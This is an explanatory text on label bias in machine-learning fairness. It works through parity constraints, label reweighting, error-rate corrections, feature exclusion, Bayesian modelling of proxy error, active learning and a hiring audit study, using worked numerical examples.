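| Error in the data | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
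|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Some unqualified members of the advantaged group recorded as qualified | Survives | Generally fails | Survives |
| Features of the disadvantaged group understated | Generally fails | Generally fails | Generally fails |

A fairness constraint still works if the label errors don't change the statistic it uses. In the earlier court example, hidden offenders distorted the false positive rate but not the true positive rate, as long as police missed them at random. The same is true here of qualified people whom the lender overlooks at random.

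A constraint can still hold when the labels are biased and yet leave people worse off. When the data understate how many members of the disadvantaged group are qualified, the cutoffs rise for both groups under all three constraints, so the lender turns away more good borrowers in both. Blum and Stangl's constraint recovers the best classifier exactly, but their model has no borderline cases, since every applicant is either very likely or very unlikely to be suitable. With a continuous score, some applicants are always near the cutoff, and biased labels push them below it.

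Liao and Naghizadeh tested these results on credit scores from FICO, a US credit-scoring company, after artificially lowering the repayment rates of Black borrowers. Without a parity constraint, even fairly low levels of bias led the lender to exclude all Black borrowers. Every parity constraint prevented this. When the lender tried to equalise false positive rates, the gap between them grew from less than 0.01 to about 0.04, while the other two constraints were still met.

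Errors in both directions are more dangerous. Wang and colleagues consider two identical groups, one with accurate labels and one with random errors. Suppose half of each group are real positives, 30% of group 2's labels are wrong, and a model that treats the groups alike has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Only 70% of the recorded positives in group 2 are real, so the measured true positive rate there is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62, compared with 0.80 in group 1, and the model fails the test although it is fair. A model that treats the groups alike passes only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it no better than guessing.

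Wang and colleagues found something similar when they added 30% random errors to women's labels in the Adult census dataset. Requiring equal true positive rates raised the false positive rate for men from 47% to 84% and cut accuracy for men from 80% to 73%, even though the men's labels were clean.

### Reweighting the labels

Instead of restricting the model, Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, change how much each training example counts. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness metric and that whoever recorded the labels meant to be accurate but was biased. Formally, the recorded probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones, given the amount of bias. If closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, then

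P(Y* = y | x) ∝ P(Y = y | x) × exp(λ c(x, y)).

Here c expresses the fairness metric and λ is the amount of bias. For demographic parity between two groups of equal size, c(x, 0) is 0, and c(x, 1) is 1 in group 2 and −1 in group 1. The correction therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^λ for everyone in group 2 and divides them by e^λ for everyone in group 1. If e^λ is 2, an applicant from group 2 with a recorded chance of 40% (odds of 2 to 3) has a true chance of 57% (odds of 4 to 3).

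To apply the correction, the analyst gives each positive example from group 2 a weight of 2/3 and each negative example a weight of 1/3, and does the reverse in group 1. Because λ is unknown, the analyst trains a model, compares the selection rates, adjusts λ and trains again until the rates match. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right weights, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than others. The procedure doesn't alter any label, which may help a company that fears being legally accused of training on falsified data.

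But if the groups really differ, the procedure will keep adjusting λ until it has erased that difference. For equal opportunity, c depends on the true labels, so the analyst needs further assumptions just to write down the metric.

The correction also assumes that bias multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose half of group 2 have a recorded chance of success of 10% and half have 40%, and the analyst believes the true average is 50%. If the record misses a random half of successes, the true chances are 20% and 80%. If bias instead multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the true chances are 29% and 71%. Both corrections produce the same average and fit the same records, but individuals' estimated chances differ.

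### Correcting for known error rates

If the analyst knows how often the labels are wrong in each group, the correction can be more direct. Let e₁ be the share of real successes that a group's records show as failures, and e₀ the share of real failures that they show as successes. Write ℓ₁ for the penalty the model would pay if the person were a success and ℓ₀ for the penalty if they were a failure. Wang and colleagues replace the usual penalties with

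- for a recorded success: [(1 − e₀)ℓ₁ − e₁ℓ₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)
- for a recorded failure: [(1 − e₁)ℓ₀ − e₀ℓ₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

On average, these penalties equal those that the true labels would give. In the hiring example, e₁ is 0.5 and e₀ is 0 in group 2, so a recorded success has the penalty 2ℓ₁ − ℓ₀ and a recorded failure has ℓ₀. For each recorded success, there is on average another success that was wrongly recorded as a failure. The 2ℓ₁ counts both successes, and subtracting ℓ₀ cancels the penalty from the wrong record.

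The fairness constraint needs correcting as well. Wang and colleagues use

TPR* = (1 − e₁) × TPR + e₁ × FPR,

but this holds only if the prediction is unrelated to the truth once the recorded label is known. That describes a model that has memorised its training labels. It conflicts with the paper's own assumption that errors are random among people with the same true label. In the earlier example of a court, where police missed half of group 2's offenders, the formula gives a true positive rate of 0.54 instead of the correct 0.75. The paper's formula for the true gap that remains after equalising the measured rates has the same problem. When errors are random, the correct version is

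TPR* = [P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 1) − e₀ × P(Ŷ = 1)] / [P(Y = 1) − e₀].

When police also make false records for 5% of non-offenders, this gives (0.246 − 0.021) / (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.75 for group 1, which is the correct value.

The correction does harm if the assumed error rates are wrong. If the managers had rated group 2 accurately, assuming that e₁ was 0.5 would turn a true 40% chance of being suitable into an estimated 80%. Wang and colleagues also offer a method that needs only the sum of the two error rates in each group, and a procedure for estimating the rates from the data. But it's impossible to tell from the data alone whether a group has many hidden successes or just few successes.

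### Leaving out a feature

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, shows that giving a model more features can hurt when the label is biased. Analysts usually include every available feature because they assume that extra information cannot hurt.

Let S = E[Y | X] be the best prediction of the proxy label without a feature Z, and C = E[Y | X, Z] the best prediction with it. Write D = C − S for the change that the feature makes. Among people with the same X, D averages zero, so expanding the squares gives

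E[(C − Y*)²] − E[(S − Y*)²] = E[D²] − 2E[D × Y*].

The left side is how much adding the feature increases error on the true outcome. E[D²] is never negative, so the feature can help only if it tends to raise predictions for people whose true outcome is high.

If C is linear in Z, then D = k(Z − E[Z | X]), where k has the same sign as the correlation between Z and the proxy label among people with the same X. If Z's correlation with the true outcome among those people has the opposite sign, E[D × Y*] is negative and both terms increase the error. The rule is therefore to exclude a feature if, given the other features, its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs.

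This rule covers only the clearest cases. By the same algebra, a linear model does better without the feature whenever the feature's conditional covariance with the true outcome is less than half its conditional covariance with the proxy, even if both covariances are positive.

### Neighborhoods and arrests

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the rule with a simple model in which a person's arrests depend on their behavior and on how heavily police patrol their neighborhood. The analyst predicts future arrests, a proxy for future offending, from past arrests alone or from past arrests and neighborhood.

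Among people with the same number of past arrests, those in heavily policed neighborhoods have probably offended less, because it takes fewer offenses there to build up the same record. They are therefore less likely to offend in the future, but more likely to be arrested, because the police are still nearby.

In the model, every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing and behavior each have a direct effect of 0.4 on arrests, and the covariance between past and future behavior is also 0.4. If policing is unrelated to behavior, the researchers' formulas give the neighborhood a conditional covariance of 0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4 = 0.31 with future arrests and 0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.06 with future offending. The signs are opposite, so the analyst should leave the neighborhood out.

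| Prediction based on | Mean squared error, future arrests | Mean squared error, future offending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighborhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighborhood makes the model predict arrests much better, but it now predicts offending worse than giving everyone the same score would.

The answer changes if people in heavily policed areas really do offend more. In this example, the signs stop being opposite when the correlation between policing and behavior exceeds about 0.09, but including neighborhood still makes the model worse until the correlation reaches about 0.38. An analyst who includes it because crime is slightly higher there may therefore still do harm.

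The researchers also simulated future offending using records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The model without location did better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and arrest record, and the model with location did better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend again. Real arrest data cannot show which of these conditions holds.

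Health records allow a better test. Using the synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team released, the researchers trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used the 128 that remained after past costs and demographic variables were removed. At every program size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. This supports the rule, though diagnosed conditions are an imperfect measure of need.

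Leaving out features can remedy only some kinds of label error. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features, adding a feature generally helps or makes no difference.

### Modelling the error instead

The neighborhood contains useful information about offending, but a model trained on arrests gets the direction of that relationship wrong. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) propose keeping neighborhood as a feature and modelling the error in arrests as a measure of offending. In the first layer of their model, true offending depends on the neighborhood and past offending. In the second, arrests depend on true offending and the neighborhood. The analyst also supplies priors, probability distributions that express what is known about each relationship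 before the data are seen.

In the example above, a model built on the correct relationships would predict future offending as 0.19 × past arrests − 0.08 × policing. Its squared error would be 0.97, slightly better than the 0.98 of a model that leaves out the neighborhood. In the researchers' simulations, the Bayesian model was about as accurate as a regression trained on the true outcomes, and its errors were unrelated to neighborhood.

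The priors in those simulations were centred on the right answers. An analyst cannot learn from arrest data how policing relates to offending or how strongly offending leads to arrest, and so has to know both beforehand. If policing and behavior are unrelated but the analyst assumes a correlation of 0.3, the model fits the observed arrests just as well as it would under the true assumption, but the error rises to 1.06, which is higher than the error from dropping the feature. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend varying such assumptions to see how much the predictions change, and they doubt that anyone knows enough to predict crime this way.

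Diabetes is a more favorable case. A US survey records both whether people have been diagnosed and whether their blood sugar indicates diabetes. Among people with diabetes, an estimated 29% of the uninsured are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of the insured. A regression trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk. Adding insurance status as a feature made the regression less accurate, since uninsured people get fewer diagnoses.

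Mikhaeil and colleagues instead assumed that uninsured people need more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis, and used the published estimates to decide how much more severe. The resulting predictions closely matched the rates found by blood tests. The correction worked because somebody had already measured the undiagnosed cases. It also requires the model to treat people differently by insurance status. If the error depended on race, US law might forbid the equivalent correction.

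### Collecting more labels

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not bias. If the labels are biased, having 10,000 instead of 100 only makes an analyst more confident in the wrong figure.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested this with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people label next. Some versions aim for fairness by choosing examples likely to narrow the gap between groups, or by sampling more from the group for which the model is less accurate.

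One experiment used the Adult data, in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earn more than $50,000. The researchers treated income as a biased proxy for what people deserve to earn for their skills. To simulate the true outcome, they relabelled randomly chosen low-earning women as positive until men and women had equal rates of positive labels. They then let a fairness-oriented algorithm acquire up to 200 recorded labels.

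The model was more accurate for women than for men when evaluated against recorded income, and the gap narrowed as the model got more labels. Against the simulated outcome, it was less accurate for women, and the gap widened with more labels. An algorithm that gave extra labels to the group with lower accuracy on recorded income would have given them to men.

A second experiment used 1,471 tweets, some in African American English. About ten annotators had judged whether each tweet was offensive. The researchers trained on the label from whichever annotator was most biased against African American English, and tested against labels from an earlier project that asked people to consider context. Again, the measured gap shrank with more data, while the gap against the earlier project's labels grew.

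Both experiments show what can happen, but neither estimates how often it does. The first depends on a simulated outcome, and the second deliberately uses the worst available labels. A company that averaged the labels of ten annotators would probably do less harm, unless the annotators shared the same bias. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to spend part of a labelling budget on better labels, even if this leaves the model with fewer examples.

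### Repairing labels in a hiring study

Audit studies of hiring provide unusually good evidence about label bias. Researchers send employers invented résumés that are comparable except for a randomly assigned trait such as age. If employers call back older applicants less often, the difference cannot come from weaker qualifications.

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used data from an audit study in which 40,208 résumés were sent to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The openings were for sales staff, administrative assistants, janitors and security guards, and the applicants were about 30, 50 or 65. Employers called back 19% of the youngest applicants and 14% of the two older groups, which the researchers combined.

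The researchers trained models to predict callbacks and had each select the 16% of applicants with the highest predictions. They measured unfairness as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive gap means the model favors younger applicants.

One study compared two ways of changing the training data. The first, a common fairness method, deletes randomly chosen older applicants without callbacks until older and younger applicants have the same callback rate. The second repairs individual labels. A model estimates how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of a callback. The algorithm then takes callbacks from the younger applicants whose callbacks seem to depend most on their age and gives the same number to older applicants, until the rates are equal.

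The table gives the results for one type of model, a random forest.

| Training data | Test labels | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0.038 |
| Older applicants without callbacks deleted | Original | −0.031 |
| Older applicants without callbacks deleted | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Labels repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

When evaluated on the original labels, the deletion method seemed to have overcorrected and to favor older applicants, but on repaired labels it still favored younger ones. The hidden disparity of about 10 percentage points that the paper emphasises comes from a neural network, whose gap on repaired labels was 0.095. The other headline figure, a 60% cut in the gap, comes from a random forest. Repairing that model's training labels as well reduced its gap from 0.042 to 0.017 and lowered its AUC by about a point. Both models predicted callbacks poorly,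 with AUCs below 0.6.

The contrast grew when the researchers made the data more biased. With about twice as much discrimination in the callbacks, the random forest trained on the data left after deletions had a gap of −0.038 on the original labels and 0.133 on repaired ones. In another test, they removed applicants until 90% of the younger ones and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers valued. The neural network's gap was then −0.11 on the original labels and 0.27 on repaired ones.

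*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on AI résumé screening, cites the study as evidence that a fairness assessment is only as reliable as its labels. This is also true of assessments that use repaired labels.

### How much depends on the repair method

The experiment measures the difference in callbacks, but an algorithm decides whose labels to change. Sariola and colleagues give an example in which each age group has 100 applicants without callbacks, and a model wrongly selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones. They then change 20 labels in each group and assume that the model had selected 15 of those 20 applicants, which raises the gap in error rates from 0.10 to 0.31. The gap would be zero if the model had selected none of the relabelled applicants, and 0.42 if it had selected all of them.

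There is also some doubt about which labels the algorithm changes. According to the paper, the algorithm repairs the decisions most affected by age. But as printed, it gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom being younger would have made the least difference, which seems to be the reverse.

The size of the reported change is also puzzling, because relabelling alone does not seem to explain all of it. The gap in false positive rates moves by 0.073, from −0.031 to 0.042. Based on the callback counts in the paper, equalising the callback rates in the full dataset means changing about 408 labels in each age group. Even if the model had selected every one of those people, the gap would move by only about 0.05.

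The 60% improvement has a further weakness, because the researchers used the same algorithm to repair both the training and test labels. A model that learned the algorithm's choices would do well on the test even if those choices were wrong. Testing against labels repaired by a different method would be more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that their repair may introduce new biases and that they have no record of the applicants' true quality.

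An audit study allows simpler tests that don't require repairing the labels by guessing which callbacks were unfair. Since qualifications don't differ by age on average, a fair model should select younger and older applicants at the same rate. An auditor could also change the age on each résumé and see whether the prediction changes. Both tests would reveal discrimination by age, but not whether the model picks the right people.

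### Evidence from outside the biased data

No one can verify any of these repairs from the biased data alone, because the same records fit different assumptions about the errors. A small amount of outside evidence can be enough to test an assumption. In the first hiring example, the company assumed that managers had overlooked half the suitable applicants in group 2. It could hire 200 randomly chosen applicants from that group whom managers had rated unsuitable and see how they did. About 67 would prove suitable if the assumption was right, and none would if the managers had made no mistakes.

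That evidence has to be about the construct itself. Perfectly repaired callback labels would show whom employers would have called if they had ignored age, but not who would have done the job well. If employers also put too much weight on a confident writing style, a model trained on the repaired labels would do the same.
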